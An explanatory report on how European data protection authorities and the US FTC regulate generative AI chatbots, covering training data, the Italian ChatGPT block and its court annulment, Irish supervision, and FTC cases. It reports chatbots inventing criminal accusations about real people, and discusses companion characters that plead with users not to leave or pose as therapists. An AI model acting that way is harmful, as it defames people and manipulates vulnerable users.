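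A search engine can remove the link between Anna's name and the forum page within minutes, but the EDPB acknowledges that a developer can't easily delete personal data from a trained model. The developer has to hide the information instead, which weakens the comparison with a search engine. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), from a law firm's blog, praises the EDPB for being candid about this limit and about how little a developer may know about the data it has collected, but objects that the EDPB doesn't always adjust its requirements to account for these problems.

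The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026. *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* (2026), published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, predicts small but important clarifications in the final version and no major change in its structure. The GDPR itself may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it to confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop AI, and to add an exception for sensitive data that remain in training sets despite a company's precautions. The EDPB's draft applies the GDPR without those changes.

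### The Belgian decision on users' conversations

Conversations raise a different problem from scraped text because the company deals directly with the user and can ask for permission. On 17 November 2026, Belgium's data protection authority (Autorité de protection des données) published a decision that shows when a company must ask. The decision concerns an app that lets people create personalised chatbots. It followed a complaint that the company had no valid legal basis for using their data to train and run the chatbots. The authority's announcement, *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*, does not name the company.

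The authority divided the conversations into ordinary data and special category data. For ordinary data, it accepted that the company could rely on legitimate interests to train its model. It found that the company had a legitimate aim in making its chatbots' replies more coherent and relevant, and needed the conversations to do so. It also found that users talking to a chatbot could reasonably expect this use, and that the company had several safeguards. These findings closely follow the EDPB's three steps.

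The company could not use the same ground for special category data. It needed users' explicit consent to train on that data and had not obtained it. The authority also found that the company had not been open enough about how it used either kind of data. By then the company had corrected its privacy policy for ordinary data, but not for special category data.

Special category data include information from which someone could infer a person's health, sexual orientation or religion, so many conversations mix them with ordinary personal data. If Anna asks how to word a letter to her landlord, the company can probably train on the exchange, but if she mentions that her antidepressants make it hard to work, it needs her explicit consent. Even a man's passing reference to his husband may reveal his sexual orientation. A company could try to detect and remove such passages, but its filter would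 have to scan every conversation and would miss some of them. It may be simpler to train only on the conversations of people who have explicitly agreed.

The Belgian authority's reasoning could affect much larger providers, because many chatbots use conversations for training unless the user opts out. Under that reasoning, a user who has never opened the settings menu hasn't explicitly consented to this use. But the decision binds only the company concerned, and other authorities may disagree with it.

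The authority reprimanded the company and gave it four months, until about mid-March 2027, to comply. After that, the company will owe €1,000 a day for each of the two required corrections it has not made. It had 30 days to appeal, so the decision was not yet final in early December.

A 30-day delay in fixing both breaches would cost the company €60,000 in daily penalties. The GDPR's maximum fine for breaches of this kind is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a month's penalties would be at most 0.3% of the maximum. The two amounts are not fully comparable, because a fine punishes a past breach while a daily penalty is meant to make a company obey an order. The authority chose the milder measure because the company had already made improvements. Ignoring an order can also lead to a fine up to the same maximum. Still, €60,000 a month might worry a small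 app company but would put little pressure on a large provider.

### If the training was unlawful

The Belgian announcement mentions no order to delete or retrain the models already trained on sensitive conversations, though authorities have that power. According to the EDPB, they can fine a company, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the part of the dataset it used unlawfully. Where that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or even the model, if that is proportionate. They should consider how serious the breach was, how many people's data were involved, and whether a less drastic step such as retraining would fix it.

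An unlawfully trained model can also cause trouble for companies that had nothing to do with its training. The EDPB distinguishes three situations:

- If the company that trained the model also runs it, and the model still contains personal data, the authority decides case by case how far the original breach affects later use. It may count against the company in a new legitimate interests test.
- If another company deploys such a model, that company should have checked where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found a breach. It should check more thoroughly where the risks to people are greater.
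- If the developer really has made the model anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier breach does not make later use unlawful.

A bank that buys access to a model can't inspect the training data, so it will probably rely on the provider's documents and on published decisions. The bank can learn less this way when authorities publish fewer decisions.

The EDPB says authorities can penalise a company for training a model unlawfully, and order corrective measures, even if the company later anonymises the model. But the rule on anonymous models still gives providers a strong reason to argue that their models are anonymous.

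### Replika and the protection of children

The Italian authority's case against Luka, the American company behind Replika, involved more basic failures. The authority blocked the app in February 2023 after press reports and an initial inquiry. In its final decision, on 10 April 2025, it fined Luka €5 million and ordered it to comply with the GDPR.

According to the EDPB's summary of the decision, *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot “Replika”*, Luka had not identified a legal basis for what it did with users' data before the Italian authority blocked Replika. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Replika chatbot provider Luka EUR 5 million* reports that the privacy policy referred vaguely to contracts, consent and legal authorisation without explaining which applied to which use. Users therefore couldn't tell whether Luka was relying on their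 consent, which they could have withdrawn.

Luka also claimed to exclude children but had no means of checking users' ages. Children could keep using Replika even after saying they were under 18, according to *Replika massively violates GDPR* (2025), a summary by the consultancy 2B Advice. The age check Luka introduced later still had several faults. British online safety law probably doesn't cover a private companion chatbot like Replika, but in Italy the GDPR let the authority require age checks because Luka was collecting children's data.

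The Italian authority's fine against Luka appears to stand. The authority left open whether Luka had a legal basis for training and running its model, which it may examine in a separate case. No outcome was public by early December 2026. The authority's earlier decision against OpenAI had covered the legal basis for training, but a Rome court annulled it in March 2026.

### DeepSeek in Italy, South Korea and Germany

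In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that quickly became popular around the world. Within days, the Italian authority asked DeepSeek which personal data it collected, where it stored them and whether it used them for training. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority found the reply wholly inadequate and on 30 January ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The ban was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

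DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission. It admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and suspended new downloads of its app in February 2025 on the commission's recommendation. In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent. The data included the text of users' questions, which went to a company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek stopped sending the questions, and the commission told it to have the copies destroyed. DeepSeek also added an age check and a way for users to opt out of having their conversations used for training. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

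Berlin's data protection commissioner concluded that DeepSeek was unlawfully transferring users' data to China, because the company had not shown that the data would be protected there as well as in the EU. DeepSeek ignored a request to withdraw its app or correct the problem. In June 2025 the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, leaving them to decide whether to remove it from their German app stores. Several governments, including those of Australia and Taiwan, banned DeepSeek from official devices, though mainly for security reasons.

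These measures concern how DeepSeek handles its own users' data and don't make its models illegal. DeepSeek publishes open-weight models, which an Italian company can run on its own computers without sending any data to China. That company would be responsible for how it uses personal data, including any the model retained from training.

### False statements about real people

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. A person can ask a company to correct false data and, in some circumstances, to erase data. But if a chatbot falsely accuses a nurse, the language model has no record of her that the company could correct. The model may have produced the accusation by combining her name and profession with patterns from stories about other nurses.

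The EDPB recognises that personal data obtained from a model can be inaccurate and still be personal data, which leaves a provider little room to argue that such a sentence is only a likely sequence of words that nobody should treat as a fact about Anna. In its 2026 draft, the EDPB adds that developers must consider the results of training, and that a model expected to produce personal data should meet the duty of accuracy. An EDPB taskforce on ChatGPT had concluded in May 2024 that warning users about errors is useful but does not satisfy that duty. The UK's ICO puts more weight on a product's purpose. It expects greater accuracy from a model that people use as a source of information than from one that helps them write fiction, which makes sense but is difficult to apply to a chatbot that does both.

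Several people have tested these rights. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, complained to the Polish authority about invented details in ChatGPT's account of his life. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. The company said it could block the date when someone entered the man's name, but only by blocking everything else about him too.

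In March 2025, noyb filed a more serious complaint in Norway. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT about himself, and it replied that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was invented, but the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town were correct. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT had stopped repeating the story because it could search the web for information about him, but noyb argued that the falsehood might still be in the model.

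OpenAI's European privacy policy lets people request a correction but warns that this may not always be technically possible. When it isn't, OpenAI offers to consider removing their information from ChatGPT's replies. As of March 2026, the Cross-Border Data Forum counted only one final decision by a European authority on ChatGPT's launch period, the Italian one that the court annulled. So the Polish complaint had not produced a ruling on how far a provider must go to correct personal data.

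A provider has several ways to respond to Anna, none of them entirely satisfactory:

| Measure | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain without her data | Removes what the model learned from text about her | Very expensive for one request, and the model could still invent something |
| Unlearning | Alters the existing model to suppress particular information | Developers can't yet guarantee that the information has gone |
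| Output filter | Blocks replies that contain her name or the false claim | Can block true information and affect other people with the same name |
| Web search | Lets the model consult current sources before it replies | Fails if the sources are wrong or the model doesn't search |

ChatGPT falsely described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as guilty in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. By late 2024, a filter had stopped the accusation, but it also cut off any reply that would have contained his name. As a result, ChatGPT could not discuss him or anyone else called Brian Hood.

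Erasure also suits some errors better than others. If the model memorised a false claim about Anna from a website, the provider can delete the page from its dataset and train the next model without it. If the model invented the claim, there may be nothing to delete, and the provider can only make the model less likely to repeat it. An authority could judge such a remedy by asking the chatbot about Anna many times, in different words and with web search switched off, and counting how often the claim appears. A filter that passes this test on the provider's own chatbot doesn't protect Anna from an open-weight version of the same model, which anyone can download and run without the filter.

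## Which data protection authority may act, and by what means

The GDPR applies in the 30 countries of the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. If each country's authority could rule on ChatGPT separately, OpenAI might face 30 different orders about the same model. The one-stop-shop rule avoids this for companies with a base in the EEA. When such a company's use of personal data affects people in several countries, the authority in the country of its main base leads the case.

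The lead authority must send its draft decision to the other authorities, and if it does not accept a formal objection from one of them, the EDPB settles the dispute, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The DPC is the lead authority for many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. In 2021 the EDPB made the DPC raise a fine on WhatsApp, to €225 million, as PPC Land recounts. The EU's General Court confirmed in January 2025 that the EDPB can also order a lead authority to investigate matters it had left out.

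A company with no base in the EEA has no lead authority, so each national authority can act against it to protect people in its own country. OpenAI had no EEA base when it released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Italian authority, the Garante, learned of it from the press. On 30 March it issued an urgent order that temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI cut off access to ChatGPT there.

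The Garante conditionally suspended the ban on 11 April. OpenAI had to introduce age checks and give people ways to exercise their data protection rights, according to Balboni, Bolognini and colleagues (2025) in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*. It also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*. By then, the Cross-Border Data Forum notes, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training on their data, and added an age check. The Garante kept the right to punish OpenAI later for its conduct before the ban.

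### What the block cost

Economists treated the ban as a natural experiment, because Italy lost access to ChatGPT suddenly while its neighbours kept it. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) studied more than 8,000 professional programmers who used the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared hourly output in Italy with output elsewhere in Europe, before and after the ban. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered.

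Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Google searches and the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. To estimate what would have happened without the ban, they combined data from other countries into a stand-in for Italy. Interest in tools for getting around the block rose well above that estimate. This could explain why output recovered so quickly, but they couldn't tell which programmers had relied on ChatGPT or which of those had regained access.

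The halving of output is weak evidence of how useful ChatGPT was to programmers. In a later version of the study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky studied more than 36,000 GitHub users and measured the quality of their code as well as the quantity. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Public GitHub activity is also only part of a programmer's work.

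*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues, 2023) compared the share returns of Italian companies that were more and less exposed to generative AI. Returns on the more exposed group were about 9% lower during the ban. But share prices reflect expectations, so investors may have been reacting more to the prospect of stricter regulation in Italy than to the loss of one chatbot for a few weeks. The study also covers a single country over a short period, when other news could have affected the two groups differently.

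Neither study estimates the value of the privacy notice, the opt-out or the age check, so the results can't show whether the block was worthwhile. They are also a poor guide to how much harm a block would do today. Many more people now use chatbots at work, which would increase the harm, but they could also switch to a rival product, which few could do in March 2023.

### The fine and the Irish subsidiary

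OpenAI founded an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, between the fault and the block. The Irish authority formally recognised it as OpenAI's base in the EEA on 15 February 2024. Three weeks before that, the Garante had notified OpenAI of formal proceedings. It continued with them, held a hearing in April and adopted its decision on 2 November 2024. The Garante found that OpenAI had:

- failed to notify it of the data breach of March 2023
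- not identified a legal basis for training its models before it began using personal data
- given people inadequate information about the use of their data
- launched ChatGPT without a way to check users' ages
- not carried out the information campaign ordered in April 2023.

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a new six-month campaign on television and radio, in newspapers and online. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) reports that the campaign was to explain how ChatGPT collects data for training and how people could object or have their data corrected or deleted. OpenAI called the decision disproportionate and challenged it in court.

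The court challenge automatically suspended the campaign order. On 21 March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provided a bank or insurance guarantee for the full €15 million. OpenAI did so in May and never had to pay the fine.

### Why the Court of Rome annulled the decision

The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. OpenAI had raised ten grounds, but the judge, Damiana Colla, considered only the first, that the Garante had no power to decide the case.

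The GDPR doesn't specify what happens if a company acquires its first EEA base during an investigation. The court relied on an EDPB opinion from July 2019, which the judge considered an authoritative guide although it isn't binding legislation. Under that opinion, a pending case passes to the authority where the company has its new base, and competence can change until there is a final decision. The Garante was therefore entitled to open proceedings in January 2024, but should have transferred them to Ireland once the DPC recognised OpenAI's subsidiary in February. The Garante instead fined OpenAI more than eight months later.

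The Garante had argued that it only had to transfer cases about continuing breaches. It said that the breaches it punished had ended before the Irish authority took over, and that it had already sent that authority its files on the others. This reading had some support. The 2019 opinion states that it deals "mainly" with continuing breaches, and the Cross-Border Data Forum points out that the EDPB's own taskforce on ChatGPT had referred to the transfer of cases about breaches of a "continuing or continuous nature". The court replied that "mainly" described the cases in which a change of base was most likely to matter, and did not exclude the rest.

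The court's practical objection is more persuasive. An authority would have to classify each breach, which is part of judging the case, before anyone knew whether it had the power to do so. This could be difficult with a language model, because if a company trains one without a legal basis, the breach might end when training ends or continue for as long as the company runs the model. One investigation could also be split between two countries, as happened here.

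The GDPR contains exceptions for cases that affect people in only one country, urgent measures and cases that the lead authority declines to handle. The court found that none applied. Because it decided that the Garante lacked the power to act, the court did not need to consider the other nine grounds, which included the alleged breaches and the size of the fine. The annulment therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI complied with the GDPR in 2022 and 2023.

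In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the alleged breaches. Other national authorities that were investigating OpenAI had already sent their files to Dublin, but no Irish decision on ChatGPT's launch has become public. Canadian regulators, who are not bound by the one-stop-shop, found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had from the outset collected personal data without valid consent, according to PPC Land.

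The Garante could challenge the judgment only on points of law, before Italy's Court of Cassation. In March the Garante was still waiting for the reasons for the judgment and had not decided whether to appeal. No appeal had been publicly reported by early December 2026.

Under the ruling, a company under investigation can move the case to another EEA country's regulator by opening a genuine base there and obtaining recognition before the first authority reaches a final decision. The court did not find that OpenAI had set up its subsidiary for this purpose. If a company already has a base in one EEA country, an authority in another would normally need the GDPR's urgent procedure to repeat Italy's block, and a provisional order under that procedure can last no more than three months.

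### How Irish supervision works

Ireland's Data Protection Commission prefers to deal with a product before its release. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes the Commission's supervision as a "quasi-regulatory sandbox", a voluntary arrangement in which companies discuss their plans with the regulator before they start using people's data.

Between 2021 and 2025 the DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services in this way. The Data Protection Commission (2026) names Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, X and DeepSeek among the companies involved. DeepSeek had told the Garante that European law did not apply to it. The products include facial recognition and content recommendation systems, so not all 180 are chatbots.

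AI accounts for 25% of the Irish authority's engagement with companies, and generative products account for 79% of that, according to Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. These figures imply that generative AI makes up about a fifth of all the authority's engagement. The contact is voluntary, but the authority initiated 57% of its 1,222 supervision engagements in 2025, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*. The total includes 498 engagements with multinational technology companies.

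The DPC's discussions with OpenAI about ChatGPT Agent are an example of such an engagement. ChatGPT Agent can carry out a series of steps for a user, such as comparing flights or booking a restaurant. OpenAI told the DPC about it in February 2025 and shared its assessment of the risks to personal data. The DPC asked for a demonstration of how the product worked internally, including its safeguards, and then recommended changes. OpenAI launched the product in the EU in July.

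| Product | Timing | Changes after talks with the DPC |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's language model, trained on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts | Meta paused in June 2024 and resumed in May 2025 | Clearer notices, more time to object, an easier objection form, and filters on the training data and the model's replies |
| LinkedIn's generative models, trained on members' data | Plans disclosed in March 2025 for training from November | Less data from a shorter period, stronger measures to exclude under-18s, and filters for sensitive material such as trade union pages |
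| ChatGPT Agent | Plans disclosed in February 2025, launched in July | Clearer safety and privacy information, and a warning to monitor what the agent does |
| Etsy's customer service chatbot, built on another company's product | Talks in March 2025, launched in September | A link to more information on the opening screen, and stated periods for keeping chats |

The changes at Meta and LinkedIn are more substantial because they affect which data enter a model, and developers can't easily remove data after training. The changes to ChatGPT Agent and Etsy's chatbot mostly concern what users are told. Transparency is a typical issue in the authority's work and came up in 72% of the supervision unit's decisions, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. Some companies had argued for secrecy, for instance because criminals who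 knew about a fraud detector could evade it. The authority replied that telling people afterwards doesn't replace the duty to inform them before using their data.

The most important result was a promise by several companies not to train models on emails and direct messages that their AI agents could reach through users' accounts. They had planned such training, which would have affected people who had never used an agent but had written to someone who did. The Data Protection Commission announced the promise on 4 December 2026 in *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), and stated that training on private communications does not comply with the GDPR.

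### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can read a new privacy notice or try an objection form, but they can't tell whether LinkedIn's filters catch the pages they should, or how much personal data Meta removed before training. The authority required both companies to report on how well their safeguards work, but those reports go to the regulator. The December statement doesn't name the companies that abandoned their plans, so their users can't hold them to the promise.

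It is also hard to know how much supervision changed what companies did. Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime 'challenging'* (2026) quotes Dale Sunderland, one of the three commissioners, as saying that companies have mostly accepted the authority's recommendations. That could mean the authority is persuasive, or that it asks for changes companies are willing to make. Some changes were clearly a burden, since Meta delayed its training by almost a year. Sunderland said in Echo Live's *Tech giants working closely on AI compliance, says Data Protection Commission* that Google also agreed to delay and change its Gemini chatbot.

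The authority does not present supervision as approval. It wrote of both Meta and LinkedIn that it had not approved their training or found it compliant. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Headlines from the DPC's Annual Report 2024* quotes the authority's earlier warning that engagement gives no company "carte blanche or advance approval". The authority can therefore still investigate later, but users do not learn whether LinkedIn's training is lawful.

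When outsiders can't check a regulator's supervision, they have to trust the regulator, and some campaigners don't trust Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The privacy group noyb accuses the DPC of failing to enforce the GDPR against large American companies. PPC Land reports that the criticism grew in September 2025, when Niamh Sweeney, who had spent nearly eight years at Meta, was appointed as a commissioner.

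### X and the training of Grok

The Irish authority has used stronger powers when a company would not cooperate. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using public posts to train Grok. This was the first time the authority had used this urgent power, according to William Fry's *Firm but fair DPC publishes 2024 annual report*. X promised the court to suspend its use of specified personal data, and in September it made the promise permanent. A promise to a court is more binding than one to a regulator because breaking it can be contempt of court.

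The court did not rule on whether the training was lawful. In April 2025 the authority opened a formal inquiry into that question, covering public posts by X users in the EEA. It is examining whether X had a legal basis for using the posts to develop Grok, whether X was entitled to reuse them for this new purpose, and whether it told users enough. X answered several rounds of questions, but the authority was still gathering information at the end of 2025, and no decision has become public. In February 2026 the authority opened a separate inquiry into sexual images made with Grok.

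### Comparing the Italian and Irish approaches

Urgent orders are by far the fastest tool. The Garante acted within ten days of the fault and obtained changes to ChatGPT within a month. Irish supervision of the products in the table took five to eleven months, but the companies had not yet launched them or had paused their training, so people had some protection in the meantime. Formal decisions are slow in both countries. The Garante took 19 months to go from the block to the fine, and the Irish inquiry into Grok's training had been open for about as long by early December 2026.

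Italy's approach is more open. The Garante named OpenAI, listed the breaches and published its decision. But according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the Garante removed the decision from its website after the court suspended it.

Unlike an order, a recommendation does not bind a company. But the regulator may carry out the threat behind it, as X discovered, and a company waiting to launch a product has good reason to satisfy the regulator. OpenAI had a similar reason in April 2023, when it wanted to restore ChatGPT in Italy. In both countries, the clearest changes came while a company was waiting to launch, resume or restore a service, and none of them depended on a fine.

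A court can annul an order but not a change that a company made voluntarily. The changes OpenAI made to end the Italian block did not depend on the later fine, so the judgment on that fine did not undo them. But a voluntary commitment lasts only as long as the company honours it and the authority keeps checking.

Ireland's fines are not much more secure than Italy's. The DPC has issued €4.04 billion in fines since May 2018, but a court must confirm each one before the DPC can collect it. In 2025 it imposed more than €530 million and collected €125,000, from a public education board. Almost all of the amount imposed was a fine on TikTok for sending users' data to China, and TikTok has appealed. Low collection weakens fines as a threat, but it doesn't prove that the DPC is lenient, because it partly reflects companies' right to appeal.

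### Has any European fine on generative AI survived?

In March 2026, the Cross-Border Data Forum summed up Europe's record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". In the article, this phrase describes only the months around ChatGPT's launch, and it is accurate for that period.

At least one data protection fine over generative AI appears to stand, the Garante's fine on Luka, the company behind Replika. The Rome judgment would help Luka only if the company had acquired a base in another EEA country before the Garante's final decision. In its November 2026 decision on a chatbot app, Belgium issued a reprimand and threatened daily penalties but imposed no fine. Italy banned DeepSeek without fining it.

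Luka's fine is also weak evidence that authorities can punish unlawful training, because it did not cover the legal basis for training Replika's model. Of the fines known so far, only the one on OpenAI penalised a company for training a general-purpose model without a proper legal basis, and the court annulled it without considering whether the Garante was right.

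## Consumer protection: proving that a chatbot deceived or harmed users

Chatbot providers can rarely dispute that consumer protection law covers them, so the hard part is proving a breach. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Congress left the words general because it expected any list of bad practices to go out of date. The FTC and the courts have since developed separate tests for unfairness and deception.

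### What the FTC must prove

In a policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) set out three elements:

1. A company makes a claim, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. The consumers who would be misled are acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the company targets a particular group, such as children, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would react.
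3. The claim or omission is "material", meaning that it is likely to affect what people choose or do about the product.

The FTC can prove deception without finding anyone who was deceived. It presumes that a company's express claims are material, and it generally presumes the same of claims about health or safety. A disclaimer in small print may not correct a misleading headline. The FTC doesn't pursue exaggeration that ordinary people don't take seriously, so a company can probably call its chatbot "the best friend you'll ever have".

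Unfairness has a more troubled history. According to an FTC speech on the subject, the agency used this power in the 1970s against practices that it thought violated public policy, which alarmed Congress. The FTC narrowed its approach in 1980, and by the 1990s unfairness had become "the theory of last resort". In 1994 Congress wrote the narrower test into section 45 of title 15 of the U.S. Code (2018). The FTC must now show that:

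1. the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers
2. consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury
3. benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

In its 1980 statement, the FTC said that substantial injury usually means losing money, though risks to health and safety can also count. A small harm to many people may be enough. Emotional harm ordinarily isn't enough, except perhaps in an extreme case with clear proof of tangible injury.

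### Three complaints about a chatbot

The easiest complaint to prove is a false claim about what a chatbot can do. If a provider advertises that its chatbot is "as accurate as a pharmacist", the advertisement proves that the provider made the claim, and the FTC presumes that the claim matters to customers. The FTC also expects a company to have reasonable evidence for a factual claim before making it, so investigators can ask for the provider's tests. If there are none, they don't have to prove that the chatbot is less accurate than a pharmacist. The same slogan might make the chatbot a medical device, but the FTC can act without settling that question.

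A harmful answer is a more difficult case. Suppose the provider advertises nothing about health, and its chatbot tells a man that he can safely combine two painkillers that are dangerous together. The answer is false, but it isn't obviously the company's claim about its own product. The FTC could argue instead that the company implied the chatbot was fit for its purpose. Under the 1983 statement, selling a "systematically defective" product without adequate disclosure can be deceptive. One bad reply doesn't establish a systematic defect, so the FTC would need to know how often the chatbot makes such mistakes and what the company knew about them.

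Deception is simpler to prove when a deployer's chatbot misdescribes the deployer's own service. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That was a private claim under Canadian law, but an American regulator could make a similar argument against a company whose chatbot misstated its refund policy.

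The FTC could also call the painkiller answer unfair, since unfairness covers physical injury. The provider would reply that the man could have avoided the injury by asking a pharmacist. The FTC doesn't expect people to hire experts to test everything they buy, but asking a pharmacist is free, which strengthens the provider's argument. The argument would be weaker for someone in a suicidal crisis. The FTC would also have to weigh the injury against the benefit to everyone who received a useful answer and the cost of any remedy. Its case would be much stronger if it could show that the company had rejected an inexpensive safeguard.

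In a footnote to the 1980 statement, the FTC also accepts that it might not be the right agency to act on a health risk for which another agency has primary responsibility. A provider could argue that the FDA should act instead, although the FDA has in practice left general assistants alone.

Designs that encourage dependence are probably the hardest to challenge. For example, a companion app's character could plead with users not to log off, while the app's maker charges for longer conversations, without either making a false claim. The FTC would have a deception case if the maker promised that the app cures loneliness, or if the character claimed to be human. Otherwise it would have to prove unfairness, which is harder because much of the harm is emotional.

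Causation is also hard to prove, because loneliness may lead people to use the app more. An adult can close the app, and some users find it comforting. The FTC has treated undue influence over very vulnerable people as unfair, for instance when sellers offered fake cures to cancer patients, but only where the practice resembles coercion and causes significant injury. A case about children would be stronger, since they are less able to recognise or resist the pressure.

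The false claim is easiest to prove because the evidence is the company's words and a test of its product. For the other two complaints, the FTC also needs evidence of what happened to people and whether the chatbot caused it.

### DoNotPay, Rytr and the change of policy

The FTC's first large group of AI cases mostly concerned false claims. In September 2024 it announced actions against five companies under the name Operation AI Comply. According to *Rewriting Rytr*, a commentary by the law firm Reed Smith, FTC staff described three of the five as familiar schemes that sold deceptive business opportunities. The other two companies, DoNotPay and Rytr, offered tools that generate text.

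DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, to warn past subscribers about the service's limits, and not to claim without evidence that the service performs like a professional. The FTC finalized the settlement order in February 2025, after the change of administration, and does not appear to have revisited it.

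The FTC continued to bring cases of this kind under its new leadership. In April 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC cited testing that found the tool 53% accurate on general text. Such cases require little legal theory because they depend mainly on whether the company has evidence for the accuracy rate it advertised.

Rytr sold a writing assistant that could produce customer reviews, among many other kinds of text. A user could enter a few words and receive a detailed review describing experiences the user had never mentioned. The FTC alleged that Rytr had given its users the means to deceive others and that offering the review feature was unfair, rather than relying on a false advertisement by Rytr. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. The FTC's order stopped Rytr from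 selling any service dedicated to generating reviews.

On 22 December 2025 the FTC, now chaired by Ferguson, set that order aside. Its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cites the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told the agency to review its past orders. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the FTC concluded that the facts in its complaint did not amount to a violation of section 5 and that the order burdened innovation without benefiting consumers. This was the FTC's first action to carry out the plan.

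Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* interprets the reversal as a sign that the FTC will want evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI product unfair, particularly when the product has both lawful and unlawful uses. Every general-purpose language model has both. Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* quotes the agency's promise to pursue companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI". The reversal therefore makes unfairness cases harder to bring but doesn't affect cases over false claims about capabilities, which are the easiest.

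### The 2025 study of companion chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC sent information orders to seven companies that offer chatbots capable of acting as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* describes this as a study, though many news reports treated it as an investigation of wrongdoing. The FTC can order such reports without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The companies still had to respond, normally within 45 days, and have an official swear to their answers.

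The FTC asked for the kind of evidence that the harder cases lack. It asked each company how many minutes users spend in a chat session and in a day, at the median and for the heaviest users, broken down by age group. It also asked how the company makes money from longer use and what it has done to lengthen that use. Other questions were about tests for harmful effects before and after release, and about each safeguard the company considered but rejected, and why. The answers could show whether a company knew that its design harmed some users and had a practical alternative.

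In the order, the FTC also asks about claims companies made through their chatbots' replies, and about characters that pose as licensed professionals. FTC staff evidently think a chatbot's words can count as its provider's claims. Courts do not have to accept this view, but if one did, a provider whose character told a teenager it was a qualified therapist could be in much the same position as DoNotPay.

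As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published a report from the study. Any report will combine or anonymise companies' confidential information, so readers may learn what the industry does but not which companies do it. The FTC can use what it has learned to open cases.

### The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC had investigated OpenAI once before. In July 2023 it demanded documents about the company's data security and about false statements that ChatGPT made about real people, but no public decision followed.

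The current investigation is broader. It began in the summer of 2026 and became public on 30 September, when CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* linked it to growing concern about the dangers of AI. Leading technology executives had signed a voluntary AI accord at the White House a day earlier (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

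By mid-October the FTC had sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported them, and an FTC spokesperson confirmed them in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands run to about 50 pages for each company and cover safety and security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. With the marketing materials and incident records, the FTC can compare what each company told customers with what the company knew, which is the basis of a deception case.

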